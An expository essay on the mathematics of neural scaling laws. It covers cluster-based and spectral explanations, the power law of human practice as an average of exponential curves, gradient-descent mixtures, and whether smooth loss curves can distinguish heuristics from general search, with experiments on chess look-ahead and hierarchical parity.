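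The structure of the data depends largely on whether p exceeds a certain threshold. Above the threshold, one cluster extends across the whole grid and dominates the data. The task is then to approximate a single surface, and the exponent is c divided by the surface's dimension, where c is 2 for constant pieces and 4 for linear ones. Far above the threshold, the surface has as many dimensions as the grid, so with linear pieces and a 12-dimensional grid the exponent is 4/12, or 1/3.

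At the threshold there are many separate clusters, and their sizes follow a power law. On a grid with at least six dimensions, the size of the kth largest cluster falls as k^(−2). Brill equates these clusters with the quanta of Michaud and colleagues, with α = 1. Below the threshold, very large clusters become rare, but Brill expects similar scaling.

Even with separate clusters, the exponent can come from gradual fitting. Each cluster is a four-dimensional surface on which a model's error falls with an exponent of c/4. If the error falls fast enough, most of the remaining loss comes from clusters the model hasn't reached, and the overall exponent depends on the cluster sizes, which make it 1 for parameters and 1/2 for data. If the error falls more slowly, most of the loss comes from large clusters that the model has only partly fitted, and the overall exponent is c/4.

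The dividing line for parameters is c/4 = 1, the value that linear pieces give. For data it is c/4 = 1/2, so linear pieces are on the discrete side and constant pieces are on the line. The discrete-skill model has an equivalent condition, because its exponent also changes when the loss on individual skills falls too slowly.

Brill tested the formulas on simulated clusters, using a form of nearest-neighbor regression that was given each point's cluster as an input. Across 50 random datasets, the losses matched the predictions well. This confirms the derivation, but it doesn't show that text or images form such clusters, or that a neural network would treat them the same way. The predicted exponent for data, 1/2, is higher than both estimates for Chinchilla. Brill suggests that language models could still use data more efficiently, but the gap could also mean that Brill's model doesn't describe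 language.

### Do scaling laws reflect only pairwise statistics?

Some AI researchers draw a stronger conclusion from the spectral models, that if covariances are enough to produce a scaling law, then scaling laws reflect nothing else. Covariances are second-order statistics, meaning that they involve only two variables at a time. Capabilities such as writing a working program depend on more complicated structure, so on this view we could learn little about them from the loss curve.

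Maloney and colleagues obtained the full scaling law from a Gaussian distribution with zero mean, which has no structure beyond its covariances. A model trained on their data, however large, can learn only to estimate a weighted sum. So the power law alone isn't evidence that a network has learned grammar, arithmetic or planning.

But a condition can be sufficient for a power law without being necessary. In the multitask parity experiment, for example, the loss followed a rough power law even though covariances between inputs and answers could not help predict the answers, because no single input bit was correlated with the correct answer. Other researchers have found power laws in data with no power-law structure.

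"Second-order" is also ambiguous, because it depends on which variables one starts from. If a model uses the product of two inputs as a feature, the variance of that feature depends on fourth-order moments of the inputs. The covariance matrix of a network's features can therefore contain a great deal of higher-order information about the raw data.

The best counterexample comes from language. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponent with which loss falls as training data grows from two properties of a text. First, the correlation between pairs of tokens n positions apart falls as n^(−β). Second, the uncertainty about the next token given the previous n tokens approaches its floor as n^(−γ). This uncertainty depends on all n tokens jointly, so pairwise correlations don't determine it.

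With D training tokens, random fluctuations in the measured correlations have a size of about D^(−1/2). A correlation at distance n stands out from this noise only if n^(−β) is larger, so a model can make use of about D^(1/(2β)) previous tokens. Putting this number into n^(−γ) gives

L(D) − L∞ ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

If β is 3/4 and γ is 1/2, the exponent is 1/3. If γ is 1/4 instead, the exponent is 1/6, although the pairwise correlations fall off just as before.

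Cagnetta and colleagues compared this formula with transformers that they trained from scratch on two collections of text.

| Text | β | γ | Predicted exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short generated stories) | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 |

The measured curves agreed with both predictions, without adjusting any constants to fit the exponents. However, the models could use at most a few tens of previous tokens, far fewer than large language models do. Cagnetta and colleagues also had to estimate γ from the losses of trained models, because counting long sequences directly is infeasible, though different architectures gave consistent values.

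Their derivation assumes that a network quickly learns to use whatever context is within reach. They expect kernel methods and shallow networks to fail at this and to have much worse exponents. If they are right, learned representations matter for the exponent on real text even though random features are enough for a power law on Gaussian data.

Other theories also don't rely only on a fixed covariance spectrum. In *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (2026), the power law comes from gradually uncovering the features of a layered function, and a method adapted to the layers needs less data to find them than kernel methods do. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) analyzes a two-layer network that learns its features in a task where the importance of successive directions falls as a power law. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps'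 Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives scaling laws from word frequencies, through vocabulary growth and long-range dependence in text.

The claim about capabilities is reasonable for the exponent but too strong for the loss. A predictor that uses only the previous ten tokens can't have an average loss below the uncertainty that remains about the next token given those ten. If a model's loss on the same text is lower than that, the model must be using more than ten tokens of context, whatever the slope of its loss curve.

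## Averages of exponential curves and the dispute over human practice

Psychologists argued about the meaning of a power law long before neural networks had scaling laws. When people practice a task, their average response time falls roughly as a power of the number of trials. In the early 1980s, two researchers attributed this curve to a specific learning mechanism. Later work showed that averaging alone can produce a power law, even if nobody in the group follows one. The same mathematics applies to neural networks, because training removes different parts of the error at different rates.

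### The power law of practice

Engineers already knew such curves from industry. As Novikov recounts, T. Wright noticed in 1936 that the labor per aircraft fell by the same fraction each time the total number built doubled. With an exponent of 1/3, that fraction would be about 21%.

Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom argued in 1981 that human practice follows the same law and explained it by chunking. A chunk is a pattern a person has stored as a unit and can handle faster than its separate parts. In their theory, people form chunks at a steady rate, but larger patterns recur less often, so new chunks help on fewer and fewer trials.

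*Learning by Chunking* (Rosenbloom and Newell, 1982) applied a limited version of the theory to a reaction-time task with 1,023 choices. On each trial, some combination of ten lights comes on and the person presses the matching buttons. A particular state of two of the lights comes up on about one trial in four, while a particular pattern of all ten comes up on only one in 1,023. The model was a program of if-then rules, and it took fewer processing cycles per response with practice.

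A working model shows that chunking could explain the slowdown, but other mechanisms might explain it equally well. The psychologist William Estes warned in 1956 that any average learning curve could come from infinitely many collections of individual curves.

Suppose one person halves their errors with every session and another with every ten sessions. If both start with an error rate of 100%, their average is about 25% after ten sessions and 12.5% after twenty. The average therefore falls by three quarters in the first ten sessions and by half in the next ten, whereas an exponential curve would fall by the same percentage both times. The average falls more slowly in the second ten sessions because the faster person has almost no errors left to remove, even though both people keep improving at their own constant rates.

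### Fitting each learner separately

Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort tested the power law on individual learners in *The Power Law Repealed* (2000). They fitted power and exponential functions to 7,910 learning series from 475 people, drawn from 40 data sets in 24 experiments. The exponential fitted better in every unaveraged data set, but averaging the series shifted the comparison in favor of the power function.

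This is strong evidence against using the average curve to describe individuals, but weaker evidence that individuals learn exponentially, because it compares only two candidates. Three of the same researchers later considered others in *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues). They point out that power and exponential functions both assume that improvement slows from the first trial onwards, although there are clear exceptions. They used hierarchical models, which estimate each person's curve together with the variation between people, and corrected for the greater flexibility of some candidate laws. In a clear majority of the types of experiment they examined, the results supported a delayed exponential, in which improvement is slow at first and later follows an exponential curve.

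Fitting individuals separately also has problems, because one person's data are much noisier than a group average. Estes and Maddox (2005), in *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits*, treat the choice between individual and averaged data as a tradeoff between risks.

Analyzing each person separately removes one source of variation, but others may remain because an individual's curve may also be an average. Murre and Chessa (2011), in *Power laws from individual differences in learning and forgetting*, note that a single student learning foreign words could show a power law if some words are much easier than others. The components of a single word's representation might differ in the same way.

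### From mixed rates to a power law

Murre and Chessa proved that for some distributions of learning rates, the average of exponential curves is a power law. Let each learner's error be e^(−μt), where t is the amount of practice and μ is that learner's rate. If f(μ) is the density of rates in the group, the average error is

E(t) = ∫ e^(−μt) · f(μ) dμ

Suppose that the rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers:

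f(μ) = μ^(s−1) · e^(−μ/b) / (Γ(s) · b^s)

The shape s determines how unequal the rates are, b sets their scale, and Γ(s) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Multiplying f(μ) by e^(−μt) turns e^(−μ/b) into e^(−μ(t+1/b)) and leaves everything else as it was. The integral is therefore that of another gamma distribution, with scale b/(1+bt) instead of b, and the result is

E(t) = (1 + bt)^(−s)

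With s = 1/3, the average has the exponent of the running example. The calculation also shows which learners still make errors. If we weight each learner by their remaining error, the mean rate at time t is s · b/(1+bt), which keeps falling. For b = 1:

| Practice t | Average error | Mean learning rate, weighted by remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.042 |
| 63 | 0.25 | 0.0052 |
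| 511 | 0.125 | 0.00065 |

No individual rate changes in this table. The average slows down because the remaining errors belong increasingly to slow learners.

This happens only when the rates differ a great deal. A gamma distribution with s = 1/3 has a standard deviation about 1.7 times its mean, and about 11% of the learners have rates below 0.3% of the mean. Such a wide spread would be surprising among volunteers in a laboratory, but less so among thousands of items of very different difficulty. With s = 25, the standard deviation is only a fifth of the mean, and the average curve is close to an exponential for most of its fall.

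Murre and Chessa also simulated experiments with 20 rounds of practice, drawing the learners' rates from a gamma distribution with s = 1. The power function fitted the average better than the exponential once the group had more than a few learners. For larger groups, the exponential fitted better only when the rates varied very little. The simulations left out measurement noise, and Murre and Chessa say such noise tends to favor power functions even more.

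### Slow learners determine the exponent

The average has a power-law tail even if the rates do not follow a gamma distribution. After a long time t, learners with rates well above 1/t have almost no errors left, and those with rates well below 1/t have hardly improved. The remaining error is therefore roughly proportional to the share of learners slower than 1/t. If the density of rates near zero is c · μ^(s−1), this share falls as t^(−s), and the exact tail is

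E(t) ≈ c · Γ(s) · t^(−s)

The fast rates don't affect the exponent, which is why Murre and Chessa found the same 1/t tail for uniform, half-normal and exponential distributions of rates. (A half-normal distribution is the right half of a bell curve centered on zero, and an exponential distribution is a gamma distribution with s = 1.) All three densities are finite and positive at zero, so s is 1 in each case. If all three densities equal 1 at zero, the averages are as follows.

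| Distribution of rates | Average error at t = 1 | At t = 10 | At t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.500 | 0.0909 | 0.00990 |
| Half-normal | 0.584 | 0.0985 | 0.01000 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.632 | 0.1000 | 0.01000 |

By t = 100, the three averages differ by about 1%, although one group has no learners with rates above 1 and another has many. An exponent of 1/3 requires the density of rates to grow without limit as the rate μ approaches zero, in proportion to μ^(−2/3).

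If there is a slowest rate, the power law eventually ends. *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023) analyzes rate distributions shifted to the right so that no very slow learners remain. Adding a minimum rate m to every rate multiplies the average by e^(−mt). With m = 0.001, this factor is 0.94 at t = 63 but only 0.37 at t = 1,000, so the power law holds up to a few hundred units of practice and then gives way to an exponential. The paper also shows that averaging power functions tends to produce a power of the logarithm, so individual power laws don't guarantee a power law in the group either.

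Murre and Chessa cite an analysis of more than 200 forgetting studies, most using data averaged over participants, in which 1/(1+t) fit the data best. If each person forgets exponentially, forgetting rates must be exponentially distributed across people to produce this average, so many participants would forget little or nothing during the experiment. Murre and Chessa find this plausible because laboratory studies often test memory after short intervals. But this inference assumes that individual forgetting is exponential, which the averaged curve can't establish.

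### What Bernstein's theorem allows

The mathematician Sergei Bernstein proved that a curve is a mixture of decaying exponentials with non-negative weights if and only if it is completely monotone. This means that the curve is never negative and never rises, and that its successive derivatives of every order alternate in sign.

A pure power law meets this condition. The first derivative of t^(−1/3) is negative, the second is positive, the third is negative, and so on. Its mixture is

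t^(−1/3) = [1/Γ(1/3)] · ∫ μ^(−2/3) · e^(−μt) dμ

with the integral running from zero to infinity. The weights have an infinite total, because t^(−1/3) is infinite at t = 0. The curve (1+bt)^(−1/3) starts at 1 and avoids this problem.

A mixture of plain exponentials has a positive second derivative, so it can't become steeper as it falls. A group average that starts flat and then drops more steeply therefore can't be such a mixture. Neither can a curve that reaches a plateau and then drops again, a pattern psychologists reported for telegraph operators in 1899.

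For power laws, however, the theorem guarantees a mixture whether or not the learning process contains any exponential components. At least three different processes give (1+bt)^(−1/3) exactly, at every value of t:

- Each learner improves exponentially, and the rates follow a gamma distribution with s = 1/3.
- Each learner goes from making only errors to making none at a single moment, and the share who have not yet done so at time t is (1+bt)^(−1/3).
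- All learners are identical, and each one's error E falls at the rate (b/3) · E⁴, so every individual follows the power law.

Recording individual errors would separate these processes at once, but no measurement of the average could.

### Recovering the rates from the curve

If we know that the components are exponential, an average curve known exactly determines the distribution of their rates. Murre and Chessa derive this from the fact that the average is the Laplace transform of the rate distribution. Different distributions have different transforms, so only a gamma distribution of rates gives exactly (1+bt)^(−s). Similarly, the average is exactly exponential only if all the rates are equal.

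An exponential curve for one person counts against a mixture of exponential components with widely different rates within that person. It doesn't rule out sudden learning, because if each item is learned in a single jump at a random time, the average over many items can also be exponential, as in Hutter's memorization model.

Assuming that the components are exponential is not enough to recover their rates reliably from noisy data. Averaging smooths over differences in the distribution of rates, so a small error in the curve can lead to a very large error in the inferred rates.

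An example with an exponent of 1/3 shows how little of the distribution of rates can be recovered from the curve. The sum of infinitely many decaying exponentials with rates 1, 1/8, 1/64 and so on, and weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, stays within 1.4% of 1.288 · t^(−1/3) from t = 1 onwards. An exact power law requires every positive rate, but this sum has none between 1/8 and 1. An experimenter whose measurements were accurate to 2% couldn't tell whether the distribution had such gaps.

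If each rate in a sum of exponentials is a quarter of the one before, with weights chosen to match, the sum differs from a power law by only about 0.12% once t exceeds 3. Most training curves are too noisy to show such a small difference, so a fitted list of rates may describe the curve very well without resembling the rates that produced it.

### Gradient descent as a mixture of exponentials

Machine learning researchers also average over their basic observations. Viering and Loog define the usual learning curve as an expectation over many possible training sets, because the result for a single training set can deviate from the expected behavior. But even with one network and one training set, gradient descent can produce a mixture of exponentials.

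Gradient descent is the standard way to train a network. At each step it changes the parameters slightly, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Near a minimum, the loss is approximately a bowl that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. Let λᵢ be the curvature in direction i, and let η be the step size. One step multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηλᵢ. The loss depends on the square of this distance, so Novikov writes the reducible loss after t steps as

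L(t) = Σ cᵢ · (1 − ηλᵢ)^(2t) ≈ Σ cᵢ · e^(−2ηλᵢt)

where cᵢ is the loss due to direction i at the start. With η = 0.1, a direction of curvature 1 loses half its error in a little over three steps, while a direction of curvature 0.01 takes about 350. The total slows down for the same reason as the group average: the remaining error is concentrated in the slow directions.

Suppose the curvatures fall with rank as i^(−q) and the starting losses as i^(−r), with r greater than 1. After t steps, gradient descent has removed most of the loss in the first t^(1/q) directions, up to a constant factor. The total loss left in the other directions is proportional to t^(−(r−1)/q). If q and r are both 3/2, the exponent is 1/3 and the sum is the same as for skills with Zipfian frequencies that each improve exponentially. The exponent is also 1/3 if q = 1 and r = 4/3, or if q = 3 and r = 2. The curve determines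 only the ratio (r − 1)/q, so even a researcher who knew that training followed this formula couldn't recover the curvatures from the exponent.

The components are better justified here than in psychology, because the directions and their curvatures follow from the loss function. But they are not necessarily skills, since changing the parameters along one direction may slightly improve predictions on many unrelated inputs. The formula also assumes that the curvatures stay fixed during training, which is a good approximation near a minimum or in very wide networks but can fail elsewhere.

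Most training runs estimate the best direction from a small random batch of examples at each step, so the estimate is noisy. With a constant step size, this noise keeps the loss above its minimum. In Novikov's formula, the remaining gap is proportional to the step size. A researcher who attributes this gap to unpredictability in the data will get the irreducible loss wrong, and therefore the exponent too.

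### Does a learning curve reveal anything about the learner?

Novikov concludes from these similarities that three kinds of variation produce power laws: differences between learners, differences in how often situations occur, and differences in how quickly parts of the error shrink. Each can give an exponent of 1/3.

| What varies | Setting |
|---|---|
| Learning rates of individuals | Gamma distribution with s = 1/3 |
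| Frequencies of situations | Fall as k^(−3/2) |
| Curvatures of the loss | Fall as i^(−3/2), with starting losses in proportion |

For this reason, Novikov warns against judging a system's internal structure from its learning curve, which he calls "methodologically incorrect". He also argues that the shape of the curve mainly reflects the learner's environment. If that is right, much of the effort to infer mechanisms such as chunking from practice curves was misguided.

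Novikov's proofs assume a simple learner that either has or hasn't mastered each situation, and mastering one doesn't help with any other. He acknowledges that this leaves out transfer between skills, interference and generalization. The narrow conclusion still holds, because two mechanisms that produce the same curve are enough to show that the curve can't identify either of them. Adding more realistic mechanisms as candidates would only make identification harder.

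The general conclusion, that a curve reveals nothing about internal structure, would require showing that every structure is compatible with every curve. Novikov's own results contradict that. He proves that in his model, performance can't get worse unless the learner forgets or the environment changes, so a decline would be evidence about the learner or its surroundings. He also suggests that in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a curve that is exponential in computing steps but follows a power law in the number of real trials points to a process with two levels.

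These inferences also depend on the assumed model of the learner. Novikov applies his result about forgetting to double descent, in which a model's test error rises and then falls again as the model grows. But later in the paper he gives the standard explanation, which involves neither forgetting nor a changing environment: predictions become highly variable when the model has just enough parameters to fit its training data. His proof holds for learners that master separate situations, but it doesn't apply to every learner whose error rises.

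The claim about the environment has a similar weakness, because even in Novikov's model a power law can come from the learner alone. He derives different curves from different frequencies of situations while keeping the learner fixed, so only the environment can make a difference in that comparison. Elsewhere in the paper, he makes all situations equally common and lets the probability of mastering a new one depend on how much the learner already knows. Depending on that relation, the curve is exponential, S-shaped or a power law. If the probability falls as the cube of the remaining error, the error falls at a rate proportional to its fourth power, which gives a power law with an exponent of 1/3.

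His formulas also suggest an experiment that could distinguish some of the mechanisms. Novikov considers training with one set of frequencies and testing with another. If training presents K situations equally often, the expected error after D examples is (1 − 1/K)^D, whatever the frequencies in the test. Under this training, a power law caused by unequal frequencies would become exponential, but one caused by a learner that slows down as it improves would remain a power law.

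That prediction again assumes that learning one situation doesn't help with the others. Suppose a learner needs 1,000 examples to find a rule that covers every situation. Its error could then drop to zero whether the situations' frequencies were equal or Zipfian, even though most of the rare situations had never appeared in training.

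## Heuristics, general search and mixtures that give the same curve

A learner that finds one rule covering every situation can show a sudden drop in error, while a learner that collects many narrow rules improves smoothly. But a general search procedure can also produce a smooth power law with the same exponent, so we can't conclude from the smooth loss curves of large networks that they contain only heuristics.

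### The argument from smoothness

Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The aggregate loss of large networks falls smoothly as their resources grow.
2. Smooth falls in loss come from accumulating narrow rules. A general search procedure would arrive all at once and cause a sudden drop.
3. Therefore, large networks contain heuristics and no general search.

The first premise is accurate for the aggregate loss over the ranges researchers have measured. The second is partly right, since many narrow rules with Zipfian frequencies add up to a smooth power law. But it also requires that nothing else produces such a curve, and that search is either fully present or absent.

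A chess program that searches two moves ahead can use the same procedure as one that searches ten moves ahead, but it will play much worse. A network could therefore learn a general search procedure early and apply it to greater depth as it grows. If the procedure helped on very few inputs at first, learning it might also have no visible effect on the average loss.

Even if every smooth curve came from narrow rules, a smooth curve would not show that a network lacks general search. The network could contain both, with the rules accounting for most of the improvement in the curve.

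Gradual approximation can produce a smooth power law without a list of separate rules. But a defender of the argument might reply that a finely fitted surface is still closer to a collection of local rules than to search, so a convincing counterexample has to use search itself.

### A search procedure with an exponent of 1/3

Consider a hypothetical network that applies one search procedure to every input. Inputs differ only in how many steps ahead the procedure has to look to find the answer. Half of them need one step, a quarter need two, an eighth need three, and so on, so the share that needs more than d steps is 2^(−d). Each extra step multiplies the required resources by eight, so searching d steps ahead takes 8^d units of resources.

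The factor of eight could come from the number of options at each step. With eight options, there are 8^d possible sequences of d steps, and a network that compared them all in parallel might need a number of parts proportional to 8^d. It is only an assumption that parameters or training data would have to grow this way.

A network with resources x reaches a depth of d = ln x / ln 8. The share of inputs it can't solve is

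U(x) = 2^(−d) = x^(−ln 2/ln 8) = x^(−1/3)

If the loss is 1.6 nats above the floor on each unsolved input and at the floor on solved inputs, the reducible loss starts at 1.6 nats and halves with every eightfold increase in x, as it does for any other mechanism with an exponent of 1/3.

The plain version of the example doesn't follow a power law between one power of eight and the next. Depth increases in whole steps, so a network with x = 500 searches no deeper than one with x = 64. The loss stays flat over that range and then halves at 512. An experimenter would see a staircase, and the second premise would hold for this kind of search.

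The steps disappear if inputs that need the same depth require different amounts of computation, as they would if some positions had only a few sensible options and others had dozens. Suppose that the computation needed at depth d is 8^d times a random factor whose logarithm is normally distributed, and that this factor typically multiplies or divides the amount by about 2.8 (the square root of 8).

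| Resources x | Unsolved inputs, equal costs | Unsolved inputs, varied costs |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 25% | 38.4% |
| 128 | 25% | 30.4% |
| 256 | 25% | 24.1% |
| 512 | 12.5% | 19.2% |

From a depth of about two, the curve with varied costs stays within 0.2% of 1.53 · x^(−1/3), and its local slope stays within 0.005 of 1/3. With less variation in costs, a typical factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8, the curve would still rise and fall by about 6% around the power law. A smooth measured curve is therefore evidence against search with nearly uniform costs, but not against search in general.

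### Combining two exponentials

The algebra of this example doesn't depend on search. If the share of remaining cases falls as e^(−ad) and the cost x of reaching d grows as e^(bd), then the share falls as x^(−a/b). *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) identifies this combination of two exponentials as the core of many explanations of power laws. The approach is attractive because exponentials arise easily, for example in multiplicative processes and as solutions of linear differential equations.

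Random typing produces words whose frequencies fall approximately as a power of their rank, even though the text has no grammar or meaning. This happens because the number of possible words grows exponentially with length, while the frequency of any particular word falls exponentially with length.

The curve determines only the ratio a/b. Halving the unsolved inputs with eight times the compute gives an exponent of 1/3, and so does cutting them to a quarter with 64 times the compute, or by 10% with 1.37 times the compute.

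The quantization model, which assumes a Zipfian list of skills, fits the same scheme. With α = 1/2, halving the reducible loss requires four times as many skills and eight times as much data. In the search example, it requires one more step of depth, which also takes eight times the resources. An experimenter who sees the loss halve can't tell whether the network has learned four times as many heuristics or searches one step deeper.

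This also means we can't infer from a smooth power law that a search procedure is growing deeper. A visible drop in the loss isn't a reliable sign of search either. A single narrow rule can cause one if enough inputs need it, and gradual fitting can cause one when many directions in the data have the same variance.

More detailed measurements could also leave the question open. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) sets out three hypotheses about what mainly drives a smooth aggregate curve: overall training dynamics, such as optimization and noise; power laws in the loss on each token; or the network learning different tokens at different scales. The third hypothesis seems to describe heuristics, but it also fits the search example, because the network solves inputs that need less depth first.

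The example proves that search can produce the curve, but not that it is likely to. When options branch, it is natural for the resources search needs to grow exponentially. A share of inputs that halves with every step is a stronger assumption, and nobody has measured it for search in language models. Someone who already had good reasons to expect heuristics could still expect them, but the smoothness of the curve would add little support.

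### Learning a grammar level by level

Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, derived a similar power law for networks that learn an artificial language. Each sentence comes from a tree of hidden symbols. Each symbol expands into a group of symbols one level down, following one of m equally likely rules, until only visible tokens remain. The network predicts the last token from the others.

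To use distant tokens efficiently, the network has to reconstruct hidden symbols higher in the tree. It can do this by grouping strings that have the same correlations with the last token, because such strings usually come from the same hidden symbol. The method is the same at every level, but the correlations weaken by a factor of m from one level to the next. The random error in measuring them shrinks only with the square root of the amount of data, so each further level takes m² times as many examples.

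Learning another level lets the network rule out more candidates for the last token. Once it has learned several levels, each new one multiplies the reducible loss by a fixed factor f, the fraction of all possible groups that at least one symbol's rules allow. The exponent for data is therefore ln(1/f)/(2 ln m).

One of their experiments happens to match the exponent of 1/3. It used 32 symbols at each level, groups of two symbols, and eight rules per symbol. The 32 symbols can produce eight groups each, or 256 of the 32² = 1,024 possible groups, so f is 1/4. The predicted exponent is therefore ln 4/(2 ln 8) = 1/3.

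The trees in this experiment had only three levels, too few to show the full power law. The transformers' loss fell in steps, roughly where the theory predicted them, at about 340, 22,000 and 1.4 million examples. Cagnetta and Wyart attribute the steps to the fixed shape of the trees and the equal probabilities of the rules, neither of which is realistic for language. When they trained transformers on the characters of Shakespeare's plays, the loss followed a smooth power law until it leveled off at a point that depended on how many previous characters the network was given. Doubling the usable context took about seven times as much data.

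These networks don't search through candidate plans when they make a prediction. But as in the search example, they improve by applying one method at greater depth, rather than by learning unrelated skills in order of frequency. Even this description is disputable, because someone who favored heuristics could count the 256 rules at each level of the grammar as 256 narrow rules.

In the theory that Cagnetta and colleagues later tested on real text, the network also uses context from further back as data grows. By their measurements for TinyStories, doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much data and removes about 20% of the reducible loss.

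### Mixtures and unrecoverable shares

A real network may well contain both heuristics and search. Suppose that heuristics account for a share w of the reducible loss at x = 1 and search for the rest, and that the loss on each part falls with an exponent of 1/3:

L(x) − L∞ = w · C · x^(−1/3) + (1 − w) · C · x^(−1/3) = C · x^(−1/3)

The share w no longer appears in the aggregate loss, so a network that relies entirely on heuristics, one that relies entirely on search, and every mixture in between have the same curve. This means w cannot be identified from the aggregate loss, however many training runs are added.

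If the exponents differ, the shares affect the shape of the curve, but the effect can be very small. Suppose half of the reducible loss at x = 1 falls with an exponent of 0.30 and the other half with 0.36. The second half shrinks faster, so the local slope gradually moves towards 0.30, from 0.330 at x = 1 to 0.326 at x = 100. Over this range, the best single power law never differs from the mixture by more than about 0.12%.

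An experimenter who detected the bend would still have trouble recovering the shares, because the component exponents are unknown too. For example, a mixture in which three quarters of the loss has an exponent of 0.32 and one quarter has 0.36 starts with the same slope as the equal mixture, 0.33. The two curves differ by at most 0.7% between x = 1 and x = 100.

Ordinary scaling laws already have this problem, even though they have fewer unknowns. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) shows that standard fitting procedures have a Rashomon effect, in which very different parameter values fit the same data almost equally well. On one synthetic dataset, two fits had nearly the same error but made widely different predictions at larger scales. The paper's algorithm maps the range of curves whose fitting error is close to the minimum. This reveals the ambiguity, but only more informative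 data or additional assumptions could reduce it.

Heuristics and search might also work on the same inputs. Suppose a network solves an input if either method succeeds, each method fails on a share x^(−1/6) of inputs, and the failures are independent. Both methods then fail on a share x^(−1/6) · x^(−1/6) = x^(−1/3) of inputs. A measured exponent of 1/3 could therefore be the sum of two smaller exponents, neither of which appears in the aggregate curve.

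A loss curve can have a clean exponent even if the network never learns some important skills. Suppose that, in the model by Michaud and colleagues, a network never learns one skill in every M, perhaps because those skills require search and the network cannot search. The frequencies of the remaining skills still fall as k^(−(1+α)), so the part of the loss that continues to fall keeps its exponent, and its constant shrinks by a fraction 1/M. The missing skills add a fixed amount of loss, which a fit would count as part of the floor.

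With α = 1/2, about 3.2% of tokens would require a missing skill if M = 10, but only 0.1% if M = 100. If lacking a skill adds 10 nats to the loss on each token that needs it, the floor would rise by 0.32 nats in the first case and 0.01 in the second. Recognizing this increase in the aggregate loss would require an independent estimate of how predictable the text is.

### Look-ahead and learned preferences in a chess network

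The network that selects moves in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, is an example of a mixture. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) stud­ies this network. Earlier researchers had found that it learned a form of look-ahead, in which it represents future moves while choosing the next one.

Sandmann and colleagues read out the network's top-ranked move after each layer. In many chess puzzles, the correct move appeared in the middle layers, but the final output was a different move. Some of these discarded solutions were immediate checkmates. Look-ahead still worked normally in these positions, since the network represented the later moves of the correct solution and they influenced its computation. But the later layers increasingly favored safe moves over aggressive ones. When the researchers shifted the network's internal activity against this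 bias, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles whose solutions it had previously discarded.

This result makes it hard even to define how much heuristics and search each contribute to a lower loss. In such a puzzle, better look-ahead might not lower the loss, because a learned preference overrides its result. Weakening that preference could lower the loss without changing the look-ahead. The improvement then depends on how the two interact, so there is no unique way to divide it between them.

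*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found that the look-ahead also varied considerably with the puzzle set and with whether the moves led to checkmate. Some parts of the network appeared to handle future moves in similar ways across positions, which suggests something more general than a separate rule for each case. But this evidence comes from one chess network, and looking a few moves ahead is a more limited ability than searching through plans in general.

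### Reuse and shortcuts in hierarchical parity

A network can also be general by computing an intermediate result once and reusing it across many tasks, instead of learning a shortcut for each. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) designed hierarchical sparse parity, a task that allows both strategies and extends the multitask parity experiment by Michaud and colleagues.

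Each input consists of random bits and a label for one task. The tasks form trees, and each has its own small set of bits, usually a pair, whose parity is 1 if the number of ones is odd. A root task's answer is this parity. Every other task combines its own parity with its parent's answer through NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. The network is trained only on the bits, the label and the correct answer, so it has no direct information about the trees. It may compute the parent's answer and build on it, or learn the child's whole function directly.

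Minniti and colleagues start from the quantization model but let the difficulty of a computation, κ, depend on which computations the network has already learned. They approximate the time needed to learn a computation as proportional to κ/p, where p is the share of examples that require it. Learning one computation makes those that build on it easier to learn, but one of these may still be learned first if enough examples require it.

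In their first experiment, which left out the trees, a network learned 64 separate parity tasks whose frequencies were proportional to 1/rank. The loss on individual tasks fell sharply at different times, while the frequency-weighted mean fell smoothly. The transition in the mean was 22.6 times broader than that of the median task. The network generally learned more frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. Repeating the experiment with new starting values or new assignments of frequencies gave correlations between −0.63 and −0.77, so frequency explained much but not all of the order.

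In a second experiment, each of 32 tasks was the NAND of a bit of its own and a parity it shared with seven other tasks. A network that has only one of the two inputs can predict the answer with certainty when that input is 0 but has to guess when it is 1, so its average loss is half a bit, or about 0.35 nats. One task showed this pattern clearly. Its loss fell to about half a bit after the network learned the task's own bit, around step 750, and stayed there for more than 10,000 steps before dropping again. This match is good evidence that the network had half of the needed information, but Minniti and colleagues caution that it doesn't show how the network represents that information.

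The third experiment is the most directly relevant to general parts and shortcuts. The researchers kept the functions the same and changed only the ratio of questions about children to questions about their parents. They trained three networks at each ratio, which gave 96 parent-child pairs.

| Frequency of child relative to parent | Pairs in which the network learned the child first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 of 96 |
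| 2 | 7 of 96 |
| 5 | 73 of 96 |

When children were only slightly more frequent than their parents, the network learned every parent first, as we would expect if it built on the parents' answers. When children were five times as frequent, it learned most of them before their parents, so it must have learned them some other way. Minniti and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the loss from when the network learned each task. At the ratio of 5, a reconstruction that treated each task separately had a median error of 0.070 bits, compared with 0.136 bits for one that also required the network to have learned the task's ancestors.

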